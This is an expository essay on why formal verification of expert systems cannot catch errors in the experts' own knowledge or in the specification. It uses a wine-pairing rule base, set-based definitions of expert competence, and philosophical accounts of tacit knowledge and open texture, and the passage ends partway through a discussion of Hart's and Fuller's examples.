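# The gap between expert knowledge and an AI system's formal specification, and whether verification can close it

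## Expert systems, specifications, verification and validation

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets its specification, which is an explicit, recorded statement of what the system must do. If the specification's writer left something out, or if the experts who advised the writer were wrong about their own field, the system can give wrong answers even when the proof is flawless. In the 1990s, artificial intelligence researchers argued about how much verification could do about this problem in expert systems. The argument has returned now that language models write programs, and sometimes the specifications too.

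### Rules, and the people who write them down

An expert system is a program that applies recorded knowledge of some field to a task that would normally require a human expert. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) gives the examples of R1/XCON, which configured VAX computers for their manufacturer, Digital, and ONCOCIN, which helped doctors choose chemotherapy treatments. It also quotes a 1984 definition of an expert system as a computer model of expert reasoning that reaches the conclusions the expert would reach. Under that definition, a system is judged by whether it agrees with the expert, so a faithful model of a tax adviser will repeat the adviser's mistakes about tax law.

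Most of these systems held their knowledge as rules, and a small one about wine shows what rules look like. Knauf, Tsuruta and Gonzalez (2005), in *Towards Modeling Human Expertise*, built it for an experiment in which all three of their human experts changed their minds about a good many cases. They picked wine because experts rarely work for nothing and this subject was at least entertaining. The user supplies the main course (s1), the kind of preparation, such as boiled or grilled (s2), and the style, Asian or Western (s3). The output is one of 24 kinds of wine. Forty-five rules connect the inputs with the outputs, and these are the first three:

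- r1: o1 ← (s1 = fowl)
- r2: o1 ← (s1 = veal)
- r3: o2 ← (s1 = pork) ∧ (s2 = grilled)

The arrow points from the conditions on the right to the conclusion on the left, and ∧ means "and". Output o1 is a fruity red wine with little tannin, and o2 is a young red with a lot of tannin. So r3 means "if the main course is pork and it is grilled, recommend a young, tannic red". Rules like r3, which have a single conclusion and any number of conditions joined by "and", are called Horn clauses. When a dinner meets the conditions, the rule "fires" and the program outputs the conclusion.

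The rules make up the knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, matches them against the input and draws conclusions. Developers often bought the engine as part of a package called a shell and wrote only the rules.

Knowledge engineers usually wrote the rules by questioning experts and turning their answers into something a machine could run, though the wine rules came from books. O'Keefe and O'Leary note that the developer generally has to become a near-expert in the field, whereas a programmer on a conventional project could often code from someone else's specification. They also distinguish two places where knowledge can be lost. What the expert reports may differ from what the expert knows, and the program may differ from what the expert reported. These losses accumulate. O'Leary had modelled this mathematically for systems that attach numerical weights to their rules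 to express uncertainty, and he found that even a small loss of reliability could leave the weights considerably out of line with the evidence.

A statement is formal if it is in a language with exact rules of meaning. "A light red goes well with chicken" is informal because it leaves unclear whether the speaker would extend it to duck or a cold chicken salad, or whether a white would also go well. Rule r1 is formal because its output is o1 whenever s1 has the value "fowl", with no room for interpretation. To apply the rule to duck, somebody had to decide that duck counts as fowl, and the person who made the original remark may never have thought about duck. A formal specification is one written in a formal language. It is attractive because a machine or a mathematician can settle beyond dispute whether a program conforms to it. But a statement can have an exact meaning and still be false,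 since a rule recommending engine oil with fish could be written in the same notation as r1.

### Two questions to ask of a system

In 1984 the American software engineer Barry Boehm gave the standard short account of the difference between verification and validation. Verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?" O'Keefe and O'Leary use nearly the same words for expert systems and credit them to a 1987 paper that O'Keefe wrote with others. In their account, verification aims to remove errors and make sure that the system matches its specification, while validation has more to do with the quality of the system's decisions.

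Suppose, for illustration, that r1 is wrong: people who know about wine would all serve a white with boiled fowl in an Asian style, so the rule should have made an exception for this dish. The specification contains r1 as printed above, without the exception, and the programmer has coded it faithfully. When a diner enters fowl, boiled, Asian, the program finds that s1 is fowl and recommends the fruity red.

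Verification compares this output with the specification. The specification requires o1 whenever the main course is fowl, and the program gave o1, so it passes. It would pass on every other fowl dish too, since the rule depends only on s1, and a proof that the program meets the specification for all possible inputs would succeed. More verification would not help, because the program and the specification contain the same mistake. Validation compares the output with the right wine for the dinner, and the program fails the first time someone who knows about wine tries this dish.

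A coding error is different. If the programmer had typed "veel" for "veal" in r2, the rule would never fire, so it would give no answer for a veal dinner. Any decent verification would find the discrepancy without a wine expert's help.

If someone notices the trouble with boiled fowl and corrects the specification but not the program, the program goes from verifiably correct to verifiably incorrect, even though its code is unchanged and the diners get the same wine as before. Verification compares the program with its specification, so editing either one can change the result. How well the program's recommendations suit the diners changes only when the recommendations or the diners' tastes change.

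A program can also give better advice because it fails verification. If a programmer accidentally departs from r1 and the program recommends a white wine with boiled Asian fowl, it violates the specification, but the diners are pleased with the wine. O'Keefe and O'Leary rank verification at the bottom of a hierarchy of system quality, with validation directly above it, and describe each level as depending on the one below. That seems right as a rule of thumb, since a program full of coding errors will seldom give good advice. But they say only that faults at lower levels cause trouble higher up "in many cases".

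In practice, the verifiers of expert systems often had little separate specification to compare the rules with. They could still examine the rules for anomalies, meaning suspicious patterns that one can detect without knowing anything about the subject. Two rules might have the same conditions and contradictory conclusions. A chain of rules might lead back to its own starting point. One rule might be redundant because a more general rule already covers it. For example, if r1 is in the knowledge base, a further rule recommending o1 for grilled fowl adds nothing. Programs could search for such patterns, but their running time could grow much faster than the number of rules. O'Keefe and O'Leary report that one program, KB-Reducer, took 40 seconds of processor time on a base of 30 rules and 10 hours on a base of 370.

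Even a thorough search of this sort misses the faulty rule r1, because r1 contradicts no other rule and is not part of a circular chain. Completeness checks can reveal that no rule ever leads to one of the 24 wines, which probably means that somebody forgot something, but O'Keefe and O'Leary concede that these checks cannot establish that the knowledge is complete. An anomaly may also be intentional. Some developers deliberately wrote rules with the same conditions and different conclusions to offer the user more than one answer, which seems sensible for wine.

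### Other meanings of "validated"

Despite the neatness of Boehm's two questions, the vocabulary was never settled. Lydiard's *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation of KBS*, a survey of work on knowledge-based systems (a broader term that includes expert systems), discussed the confusion caused by the lack of clear terms. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) found numerous definitions in use in industry and said that new terms coined at NASA had made the agency's own communication problems worse.

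Much of the trouble comes from the word "requirements", which can mean either what people need or the document that tries to record those needs. Boehm's own article is an example. *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of university lecture slides, reproduces its formal definition of validation as evaluating software at the end of development "to ensure compliance with software requirements". The next slide gives the question about building the right product. The definition and the question agree if the requirements are the users' real needs, but if they are a document, a product can comply with them fully and still be the wrong product. Some writers on expert systems adopted the software engineers' definition unchanged and considered a system validated once someone had shown that it behaved according to its requirements. An older definition that O'Keefe and O'Leary quote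 covers both meanings by asking for correctness with respect to "user needs and requirements".

Safety engineering uses "validation" in a stricter sense, further from Boehm's question. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic systems on which safety depends, gives a general definition that refers to the requirements for "a specific intended use". This suggests real needs, but a note to the definition explains that validating software means confirming that it satisfies the software safety requirements specification. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a book chapter on the standard, considers a system that meets its specification and then behaves badly in circumstances that nobody foresaw. If "requirements" means the actual need, engineers have to say, awkwardly, that the system failed its requirements but fulfilled its requirements specification. If "requirements"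 means the specification, they have no term for what went wrong.

The chapter describes a situation that fits the standard's wording. One company sells a box that performs a certain task, and verifies that it does. Another company wants the box for a particular system, and validates it by checking that it performs the task under that system's conditions. This distinction is useful, but it assumes that the buyer knows those conditions, so it doesn't help with cases that the writer of a rule did not foresee, such as the fault in r1.

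Psychologists and other social scientists use "validity" in another sense, to mean that a test or scale measures what it is supposed to measure, such as intelligence or anxiety. O'Keefe and O'Leary take two of their terms from Fred Kerlinger's work on research methods. To assess criterion validity, researchers compare test scores with an outside variable believed to reflect the same attribute, and to assess construct validity, they compare the scores with the theory behind the test. For an expert system, the attribute is expertise and the usual criterion is some level of performance. Most developers gathered their rules without any underlying theory, so they were mostly limited to criterion validity.

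This usage is helpful because it draws attention to the measure by which a system is judged. O'Keefe and O'Leary give the example of predicting which firms will go bankrupt. In any given year, some 95 to 98 per cent of American firms do not. A program could therefore classify 95 per cent of firms correctly without identifying any that failed, and it would still seem expert to anyone who measured expertise by the percentage of correct answers.

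From here on, verification means checking, by proof or other means, that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the system, or the specification itself, is the one that was needed. These definitions follow Boehm's pair of questions but avoid the word "requirements". The psychologists' concern arises wherever someone has to choose a measure of success, but this report does not call it validation.

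The choice has practical consequences. Suppose, in the case of the faulty r1, that a testing team runs every possible combination of main course, preparation and style through the program, compares each output with the specification and finds no discrepancy. Under the note in IEC 61508, the software is now validated, and a certificate could truthfully record that. But nobody has tasted what the program recommends or asked anyone who has, so a purchaser who takes "validated" to mean that experts have examined the recommendations and found them good will be mistaken. Under Boehm's usage, the team has done a very thorough verification but has not begun validation.

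### Why the difficulty surfaced with expert systems

For some software, the two questions are nearly the same. O'Keefe and O'Leary mention compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a machine. An international standard defines legal code in a given programming language, and a compiler that gets any legal code wrong is invalid. The standard itself could still be bad, but users have agreed to write their programs by it, so conforming to it is most of what they want from a compiler.

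No such document existed for choosing chemotherapy or approving a commercial loan. Knauf, Jantke and colleagues (1998), in *Fundamental Considerations of Competence Assessment for Validation*, adopted the two phrases from O'Keefe and O'Leary and pointed out that verification cannot start without a specification firm enough to serve as a basis. The fields in which people apply AI systems usually lack an accepted domain model from which to derive a correct specification. For that reason, they wrote, there is often no better way to evaluate such a system than validation, even though whether a system is the right one "somehow lies in the eye of the beholder". Human expertise was frequently the only source of knowledge. A validator who relies on it has to worry about two gaps, one between what the domain requires and what the experts know, and another between what the experts know and what the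 specification records.

O'Keefe and O'Leary trace the difficulty to the fact that an expert system is both software and a model of human knowledge. Like any model, it will never be perfect, and it can be wrong even when the software has no bugs. The way people built these systems made the difficulty worse. Often nobody had written a program for the task before, so developers had no settled understanding of the problem and found it hard to say early on what would count as good performance. They usually began with a prototype and extended it as they came to understand the decisions they were modelling. Any specification therefore tended to be developed alongside the system, from the same conversations with the same experts, and an omission in those conversations could pass into both.

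Not everyone was sure how much expert systems differed from ordinary software. Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert, who worked for IBM and NASA on preparations for a space station, noted that many people asserted a difference, and they surveyed or interviewed developers from sixty expert-system projects to understand it better. They worried that the station's verification and validation requirements, though they followed the latest software engineering practice, might be insufficient for knowledge-based systems. Conventional projects also suffer from missing requirements. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* describes embedded systems for which different specialists supply parts of the requirements that contradict each other without anyone noticing. An engineer on those projects can hope to find the missing piece by asking the people who know it, but with expert systems it was an open question whether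 anyone knew it and could put it into words.

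## The argument for two gaps between a domain and a system's formal knowledge

In 1998 Knauf and colleagues expressed the worry about missing knowledge in terms of sets. They started with a set I of inputs that a system may receive and a set O of outputs that it can give. For the wine program, I contains the possible dinners and O the 24 kinds of wine. The target behaviour is a set R of pairs, each matching an input with an output that is correct in the domain, whether or not anyone knows it. The pair (dinner, wine) belongs to R if that wine really suits that dinner. R is therefore a subset of all possible input-output pairs, written R ⊆ I × O.

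R is a relation rather than a function because it can pair one dinner with several wines, while a function gives exactly one output for each input. Knauf and colleagues chose a relation because most chess positions allow several reasonable moves, and a set of symptoms usually has more than one interpretation. The choice also helped them define the scope of their argument, which covers fields where people perform fairly well and several answers are acceptable, but nobody has written down exactly which ones. Arithmetic is excluded because a sum has one right answer, and a program that imitated human experts would probably make mistakes.

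An expert's knowledge is a set of pairs too: E1 for the first expert, E2 for the second, and so on. S is the set of pairs that the system actually produces. Four terms relate an expert's knowledge to the target:

- An expert is consistent if E_i ⊆ R, so that every answer they give is right.
- An expert is complete if E_i contains at least one answer for every input that has an answer in R.
- An expert is competent if they are both consistent and complete.
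- An expert is omniscient if E_i = R, so that they know every right answer and believe no wrong one.

Consistency alone is a weak requirement, because a person who never answers a question is never wrong. The same terms apply to a system, with S in place of E_i, and to a team, with the union of its members' beliefs, E1 ∪ … ∪ En.

Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000), in *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, then expressed the two gaps in this notation. The first lies between R and the experts' sets, and the second lies between those sets and S, which can stand in for the specification once the system has passed verification. Knauf and colleagues held that "earthly creatures like humans" could not bridge the first gap. They were hopeful about the second and offered a procedure for bridging it, in which a panel of experts rates the system's answers alongside the experts' own.

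### Five inputs, two experts and one system

A small invented domain illustrates the two gaps. It has five inputs, a to e, and two possible outputs, x and y. The target behaviour is R = {(a,x), (a,y), (b,x), (c,y), (d,x), (e,y)}, so input a has two correct outputs and the others have one each.

| Input | Right answers (R) | Expert 1 (E1) | Expert 2 (E2) | Specification and system (S) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
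| a | x or y | x | y | x | right |
| b | x | x | x | x | right |
| c | y | x | y | x | wrong |
| d | x | no answer | no answer | no answer | unanswered |
| e | y | y | y | x | wrong |

The programmer has coded the specification faithfully. The system's four answers match the four in the specification, so the system passes verification. Three of those answers, (a,x), (b,x) and (c,x), also appear in the experts' pooled knowledge, but the system is right for only two of the five inputs.

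The mistake at e belongs to the second gap. Both experts know that e calls for y, but somebody failed to get this into the specification, perhaps by mishearing an answer or never asking. Either expert can reveal the mistake, because either will object on seeing the system answer x.

The failures at c and d belong to the first gap. If someone thinks to ask about d, the experts can notice that the system has no answer there, but neither of them can supply the missing x. At c, the writer of the specification believed expert 1, who was wrong. The recorded answer is still one that an expert really held, although one could blame the writer for not consulting expert 2.

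Expert 2 would protest about c, so the panel would at least notice a disagreement, but it could not tell from the answers alone what the disagreement meant. Expert 1 also answers x and expert 2 also answers y at a, where both are right. Only R, which neither expert has, distinguishes the two cases. If expert 2 had shared the mistake about c, the panel would not have seen any disagreement.

By the definitions above, expert 2 is consistent but incomplete, and expert 1 is neither consistent nor complete. If expert 2 learned that d calls for x, she would be competent, and a system that copied her would always be right. She would still not be omniscient, because she would not know that x is also acceptable at a. So a difference between R and an expert's knowledge does harm only if it includes an error or leaves an input unanswered.

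### What the argument assumes

Knauf and colleagues did not number their premises, but the argument needs four:

1. A target behaviour exists.
2. Nobody has direct access to it.
3. Experts are the only route to it.
4. Verification compares only the specification and the implementation.

If all four hold, verification cannot find any of the three failures in the table. Comparing the system with the experts can find the failure at e, but no available check can confirm that the experts are right about c and d. Knauf and colleagues therefore concluded in 1998 that validation can certify only that a system is at least as competent as some specified team of experts.

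Premise 4 is true by definition, though the "domain dependent" verification that O'Keefe and O'Leary describe looks like an exception. It checks a knowledge base against general facts about its subject. If the subject is living rooms, a checker might report that a description is incomplete because it has no couch, or incorrect because it has a bathtub. A program called TEIRESIAS did something similar with new rules for MYCIN, a system that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. But people have to supply the general facts, and O'Keefe and O'Leary point out that these need verifying as well and may not stay true. Such a check compares one part of what people believe with another. It might catch the mistake at e, but it would probably miss the mistake at c if expert 1 supplied both the rule for c and the general facts for checking it.

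### Whether there is a right answer for the experts to miss

Chess clearly has a target behaviour. Jantke, Knauf and Abel give an earlier and fuller version of the argument in *A TURING Test Scenario to Estimate an AI System's Validity* (1997), where they observe that a chessboard allows only finitely many positions. So there is a fact about whether a given move belongs to a winning strategy, although nobody has found a usable formula for it. Grandmasters can be wrong about such facts, even when they all agree.

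Wine is a less clear case. If "the right wine" means the wine the diners will enjoy, the right answer doesn't depend on what the experts think, and a restaurant could find out that they are mistaken by serving diners two wines and asking which they prefer. If it means the wine that knowledgeable people approve of, the experts' shared judgement determines the right answer. One expert may still disagree with the others, but there is nothing they could all be ignorant of, so by definition the first gap doesn't exist.

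The choice of standard affects how to interpret experts' changes of mind, which were common in the wine experiment. If the standard is the diners' pleasure, an expert who switches from red to white may be correcting an error, but if it is the experts' approval and most of them switch, the standard itself has changed. Knauf and colleagues note that R might change over time, but their notation cannot distinguish such a change from an expert's wavering.

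Law falls somewhere between chess and wine. A tax adviser can be wrong about whether a deduction is lawful, and a court may prove it, so there is a standard apart from advisers' opinions. But judges are experts too, and only a later decision of the same kind or a change in the law can overrule the highest court. Some people think the law simply is whatever that court decides, which would mean its judges have no first gap on questions they have settled. Others think even a final court can misread a statute, in which case the gap remains but nobody can measure it. The developer of a tax program doesn't have to settle that dispute, but does have to decide whether a right answer is one that advisers would give or one that courts would uphold.

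So premise 1 holds for chess, and for medicine insofar as the aim is to make patients better. It fails in domains where expert opinion alone determines what is correct. In those domains the first gap doesn't exist, and checking against a suitable group of experts is as good as checking against the target.

### Access without an expert's opinion

Jantke and colleagues defend premise 2, that nobody has direct access to the target, by considering why people build knowledge-based systems. If developers had a model of the domain good enough to prove the rules correct, they would have built the system from that model and would not have needed the rules.

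This seems too quick, because recognising a right answer can be much easier than finding one. Anyone can check that a school timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once, but drawing up the timetable is hard. O'Keefe and O'Leary give the example of programs that plan and schedule production. When a mathematical method can find the best possible schedule, developers can compare the program's schedule with it instead of relying on an expert's opinion. But they typically make this comparison on small versions of the problem and assume that the result holds for large ones. Developers can therefore have exact access to the target for part of a domain and no access for the rest.

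A more general objection to premise 3, that experts are the only route to the target, is that people often find out later whether an answer was right. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter on MYCIN in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book, distinguishes two standards for judging an expert system, what eventually turns out to be correct and what a human expert says when given the same information as the program. The chapter gives the example of a new blood test for liver disease, which researchers can compare with biopsies from the same patients. If the test predicts the biopsy results well, future patients may be spared the more invasive procedure. This comparison still needs an expert, because a pathologist has to read the biopsy, but she is examining the liver tissue rather than giving an opinion about what the blood test means.

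MYCIN's developers nevertheless chose not to judge the program by outcomes. They asked in what sense it would have been wrong if it recommended a treatment covering four likely bacteria and the laboratory then isolated a rare fifth that none of the experts expected. They also noted that patients who receive the best available treatment sometimes die, and that patients on unsuitable antibiotics sometimes recover. So they gave MYCIN credit whenever its advice matched the specialists', even when later events proved both wrong.

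R pairs outputs with inputs, so a right answer can depend only on the information the system receives. If two patients have identical data, but one is infected by an expected bacterium and the other by the rare fifth, a program that receives only those data has to give both the same advice. The right answer must therefore mean the best advice given those data, and one surprising laboratory result does not show that the advice fell short, though a long run of results could. If the fifth bacterium turned up in a third of the patients with those data, advice that ignored it would be bad even if every expert in the country gave it. Chance deaths and recoveries raise a similar problem, which fair comparisons over many patients also reduce.

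Outcomes thus provide indirect and often statistical evidence about the domain, but this evidence does not depend on the experts being right. MYCIN's developers had a sensible reason to prefer experts as the standard if their goal was to offer something as good as a consultation with a specialist. However, that standard could not reveal anything the specialists had wrong.

A measured failure can show more conclusively than a patient's death that an output was wrong. If a control program opens a valve and the tank overflows, that output was wrong for that input, whether or not any expert foresaw it, provided someone has decided that an overflow counts as a failure. In the five-input domain, a team that could try both outputs and observe the results would learn that the right output for d is x, which neither expert knew, and that expert 1 is wrong about c.

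Knauf and his co-authors recognized this possibility in 1998, when they wrote that experimenting with a system may uncover knowledge outside the competence of the available experts. In their notation, this means pairs that belong to R but to none of the E_i. Jantke and colleagues had given the example of chess programs, which can systematically try moves that no expert has tried and will sometimes succeed with them. They also mentioned robots and other systems that act directly on their surroundings. They said that validating those systems must become more like experimentation in physics, and they put it outside the scope of their work. Premise 3 therefore looks stronger in these papers than it is, partly because they set aside the cases where it most obviously fails.

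The same group went further in *A Framework for Validation of Rule-Based Systems* (Knauf, Gonzalez and Abel, 2002). They concede that the best way to predict a system's validity is to use it under real conditions for a long time. But they ask how anyone can be sure that the system will meet every situation it might reasonably have to handle, and how anyone can easily and definitively determine that its responses were correct.

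Both difficulties are real. A program with only 20 yes-or-no inputs has more than a million input combinations, and years of use may never produce the dangerous one. Judging the responses is also difficult, because usually only the action taken has an outcome. A refused loan cannot default, so the bank never learns whether the refusal was a mistake. Outcomes may also arrive too late or cost too much to obtain. For inputs left unobserved for any of these reasons, the validator must again rely on the experts, or on a theory that extends the observed results to new cases. A defensible version of premise 3 would be that experts are often the only practical way to learn much of the target.

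### Pooling what the experts know

Knauf and colleagues don't have R, so they estimate it by the union of the experts' knowledge. That union contains only right answers if every expert is consistent. Their definition of expertise requires consistency, so anyone who holds a false belief about the domain is not an expert by their definition. But nobody can check whether a panel meets this requirement without already having R, and Jantke and colleagues admit that an actual expert's knowledge may be "really wrong".

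If experts can make errors, the union includes those errors. In the five-input domain it contains (c,x), so the system's wrong answer at c counts as something an expert knows. Recruiting more experts makes omissions less likely, since somebody may know about d, but it may also add errors and cannot remove any. Suppose each expert independently has a one in twenty chance of giving a wrong answer to some question. With ten experts, the chance that the union contains at least one wrong answer to that question is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. With twenty experts it is about 64 per cent.

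Accepting only unanimous answers would be safer but would discard too much. The two experts agree only on (b,x) and (e,y). Requiring agreement removes the error at c, but also expert 2's correct answer there and both correct answers at a. In a domain with several acceptable responses, experts can disagree without anyone being mistaken, so agreement is a poor substitute for correctness. The group's panel procedure is subtler than the bare union because it gives more weight to ratings from experts who seem competent on the question, but it still estimates competence from the experts' own behaviour and their ratings of one another.

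The union has a further defect when answers have to fit together. Suppose two planners each design traffic rules for an island. One has all cars keep to the left and the other has all cars keep to the right, and both plans work. The union then contains both "left" and "right" for each direction. A system could take "left" for northbound cars and "right" for southbound cars, and the cars would meet head-on even though both answers are in the union. Knauf and colleagues saw the need for "context conditions", under which believing one pair can rule out believing another, but they only sketched them. Even a perfect R would not prevent this if it were just a set of pairs, because "left" and "right" are each acceptable for each direction.

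Jantke and colleagues also discuss errors that an expert shares with the system. If expert 1 supplied the answer for c and then inspects the finished program, the program will give the answer expert 1 expects, and expert 1 will see nothing wrong. They say this blindness is certain when a system's designer becomes its validator. They recommend using experts with different and even contrary views who, as far as possible, took no part in the design. O'Keefe and O'Leary also criticize asking the expert behind a system to certify that it performs at the expert's own level. They consider this convenient for legal liability but of very debatable value as validation. An outsider like expert 2 can expose the problem at c, but no panel of experts will expose an error that the whole profession shares.

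The other weak point is an assumption in the papers' description of their procedure. The 1998 paper says that the team of experts "is considered to be omniscient", and the 2000 paper says that the team is omniscient although its individual members may not be. Taken literally, this means that the union equals R and the first gap does not exist. Yet the 2000 paper also says that there is a gap between R and the experts' knowledge that humans cannot bridge, which cannot be true if the team is omniscient.

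Read charitably, the assumption is a condition on the result. Agreement with the panel shows that the system's answers are right if the panel is omniscient, which nobody can show. A certificate that omits this condition overstates the result. The 1998 paper states in its conclusions that any result holds only relative to the experts involved, the questions asked and the way the answers are evaluated. Knauf and colleagues begin their 2005 paper on the wine experiment by acknowledging that the success of such tests depends on the quality of the human expertise behind the system.

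The 2002 paper avoids the contradiction by changing the goal. In that paper, the core objective of verification and validation is to ensure that a system gives answers equivalent to those of "the best human experts". A system can meet this objective and still be wrong about d, since the best experts know nothing about d either. That may be good enough for a buyer who would otherwise have consulted one of those experts, but it isn't good enough for the person whose case is d.

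### Whether the gap is always there

Suppose expert 1 gives up the mistaken belief about c, and expert 2 learns that d calls for x. The pooled knowledge now equals R, so the first gap has closed, but the experts have no proof of this. Expert 1 was just as confident when one of the answers was wrong, and the experts' answers alone do not show that nothing is missing.

The premises therefore support the claim that experts, relying on their own knowledge, cannot prove that there is no gap, but not the stronger claim that there always is one. The 2000 paper asserts the gap without qualification, but the earlier papers argue for the weaker claim and are worded more cautiously. Knauf and colleagues wrote in 1998 that the consistency and completeness of a system with respect to R are "usually undecidable or, at least, unfeasible" to establish. The main reason, given by Jantke and colleagues, is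 that a proof would need formal descriptions of both S and R. S is completely formal, but R may be far beyond formalisation. Knauf and Gonzalez, in *Improving AI Systems' Dependability*, likewise say only that AI systems "usually" have no way to prove correctness.

A single measured failure that follows from what the experts believed is enough to show that a gap exists. Ruling out a gap requires an argument or observation that covers every input, which is realistic only for fully bounded tasks. Experts in medicine or commercial lending almost certainly have a gap, but that is a judgement about those particular fields, based on the record of expert mistakes in them.

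Knauf and colleagues sketch an extension of the formalism for systems that interact with people over many steps, where the right response may depend on what has already happened. In this version the target always differs from an expert's knowledge, because the target includes infinite sequences of actions and responses, while an expert's knowledge contains only finite ones. But this difference need not cause errors, because experts count as consistent in the paper if every sequence they produce is the beginning of a correct one.

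A theorem about a special class of systems gives the weaker claim firmer support. In *Towards TCS Concepts for Characterizing Expertise in Learning Systems Validation*, Grieser, Jantke and Lange studied programs that learn mathematical functions from examples. The program receives the values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, and guesses a rule for f after each one. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on a correct rule. A tester wants to know whether it would succeed for every function in some class. The class is usually infinite, and each function in it has infinitely many values, but human testers can run only finitely many tests, so their verdict is only approximate.

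Grieser and colleagues then asked what a tester would have to know to choose tests well, even with unlimited time. They called a selection of tests complete if, roughly, it eventually covers longer and longer stretches of every function in the class and spends only finitely many tests on anything else. They represented the tester's expertise as an oracle, an imaginary helper that correctly answers yes-or-no questions of one fixed kind, including questions that no program could answer. They found that for any such oracle, there is some learnable class of functions for which a tester using it cannot produce a complete selection.

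This result shows that no single level of expertise is enough for all learning problems. It does not show that there is a problem for which no level is enough. Grieser and colleagues also showed that a program can produce a complete selection without an oracle if another program can list rules for exactly the functions in the class.

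## Whether experts can state all they know

The second gap is between what experts know and what a specification records. It may remain even if the experts honestly answer every question, though being able to ask them makes it look easier to close than the first. Philosophers and computer scientists have given four explanations for why experts leave things out, which people often lump together as "tacit knowledge". Some imply that a complete statement of what experts know is impossible, and others only that it would take too much work.

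Recording an expert's answers can take years even for a small task. Take again a task with 20 yes-or-no inputs, and suppose that an expert can give her answer for any combination but cannot explain her answers. A knowledge engineer could record her answer to each of the million or so combinations. At a minute per answer, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, this would take almost nine years, and one more yes-or-no input would double the time. But the finished table would be a complete formal record of her answers, provided she never changed her mind. So an argument that it is impossible for experts to state what they know has to concern something other than a fixed and finite set of inputs.

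### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He argued that a skilled person relies on many details without attending to them, and so cannot list them. For instance, we can pick out a familiar face from a crowd of thousands, but usually cannot say how.

Polanyi saw an objection to this example. The police had begun to show witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which a witness could assemble a reasonably good likeness. People can therefore communicate much of what they could not put into words if they have a better means of expression. Polanyi replied that the witness still has to match the remembered features with the pictures, and cannot explain how she does it.

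His reply matters less to someone writing a specification than it did to him. The police need a likeness of the suspect, not a theory of how the witness remembers faces. Likewise, a specification has to record which answers are right, but it doesn't have to describe how the expert reaches them.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. People could state relational tacit knowledge but don't, perhaps because they are keeping a secret, assume the listener already knows it, or have not realised that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. A cyclist cannot explain how she keeps her balance, and a formula would not help her do it, but a physicist can write down the mechanics and an engineer can build a machine that balances.

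Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society and changes with it. Collins's example is riding a bicycle through traffic. A cyclist has to judge when a driver's glance means "go ahead" and how much pushing in other people will tolerate, and these norms differ between cities. Collins thought that only this kind of tacit knowledge cannot be stated even in principle, because people acquire it by living among others who have it and nobody knows another way to capture it.

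The obstacle to stating relational and somatic knowledge is therefore the effort required. Stating collective knowledge comes closer to being impossible, but the lack of a known method does not prove that none exists. Parts of the task may also be easy to formalise. Sifakis (2023) notes in *Testing System Intelligence* that logic can express the requirement that vehicles avoid collisions, but that it may not be possible to formulate rigorous criteria for success in teaching or writing. A program that learns from examples might pick up some of the local habits of cyclists, but it would not produce a statement of those habits that anyone could check.

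### Exceptions to every rule

Even when experts can put a rule into words, they may not be able to list every condition it depends on. This is called the qualification problem. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, illustrated it in a 1980 paper on reasoning with incomplete information, using the rule that people can cross a river in a rowing boat. The boat must have oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. More conditions can be added until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another.

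The argument is that nobody can list all the circumstances a rule about the world depends on, because the set is open-ended. The rule "The boat will get them across unless something prevents it" is always true, but a program cannot apply it because it cannot tell whether something will prevent the crossing. If the writer replaces "something" with a list of faults that the program can check, the rule becomes usable but is no longer true in every case.

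McCarthy's remedy, which he called circumscription, was to let the program assume that nothing is wrong unless the known facts imply otherwise. In simplified notation, the rule might be:

can_cross(b) ← boat(b) ∧ ¬abnormal(b)

The symbol ¬ means "not". A separate rule can add that a leaking boat is abnormal. The program concludes that a boat can cross, and withdraws the conclusion if it is told that the boat leaks. Circumscription therefore makes the first rule usable even if whoever wrote it never thought of leaks. The rule is still incomplete, however, and if the hull is rotten and no rule mentions rot, the program will still conclude that the boat can cross.

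Compton, Cao and Kerr took a similar view of expert systems in a paper in *The Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (edited by Kang, Hoffmann et al., 2004). They assumed that the circumstances in which a piece of knowledge applies "are never fully defined (and cannot be)". They also pointed out that if an expert's first rule was too general, there is little reason to trust that its replacement won't be. They therefore kept the cases that the old rule had handled properly and checked each correction against them, a method called ripple-down rules.

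Whether the list of exceptions is endless depends on the inputs. The wine program has only three inputs, so r3 can have at most one exception for each combination of their values, and an expert could go through them all in an afternoon. A sweet sauce, a guest who dislikes red wine and a spoiled bottle are further reasons not to follow r3, but the program has no input for any of them. For a fixed set of inputs, then, the qualification problem is a matter of effort. It becomes impossible to solve only if the specification has to guarantee success in a world where anything might matter.

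### Cases that a concept does not settle

In "Verifiability" (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked what we would call a creature that looked like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. We have never had to apply the word "cat" to such a creature, so our use of the word does not settle whether it is one. Waismann called this feature of concepts open texture. He distinguished it from vagueness, which more accurate rules can remove. One can fix a minimum height for "tall", but no definition of "cat" can cover every strange thing an animal might do. He thought that mathematical concepts were free of open texture, which may partly explain why compilers are easier to specify than medical advice.

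H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law, most fully in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that forbids vehicles in a park clearly applies to an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it applies to a toy car with an electric motor. Hart argued that legislators cannot settle such questions in advance because they do not know all the cases that will arise and have not decided what they would want in the cases they haven't imagined. Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, had suggested a harder case in 1958, in which local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but anyone who wanted a quiet park probably did not mean to exclude it.

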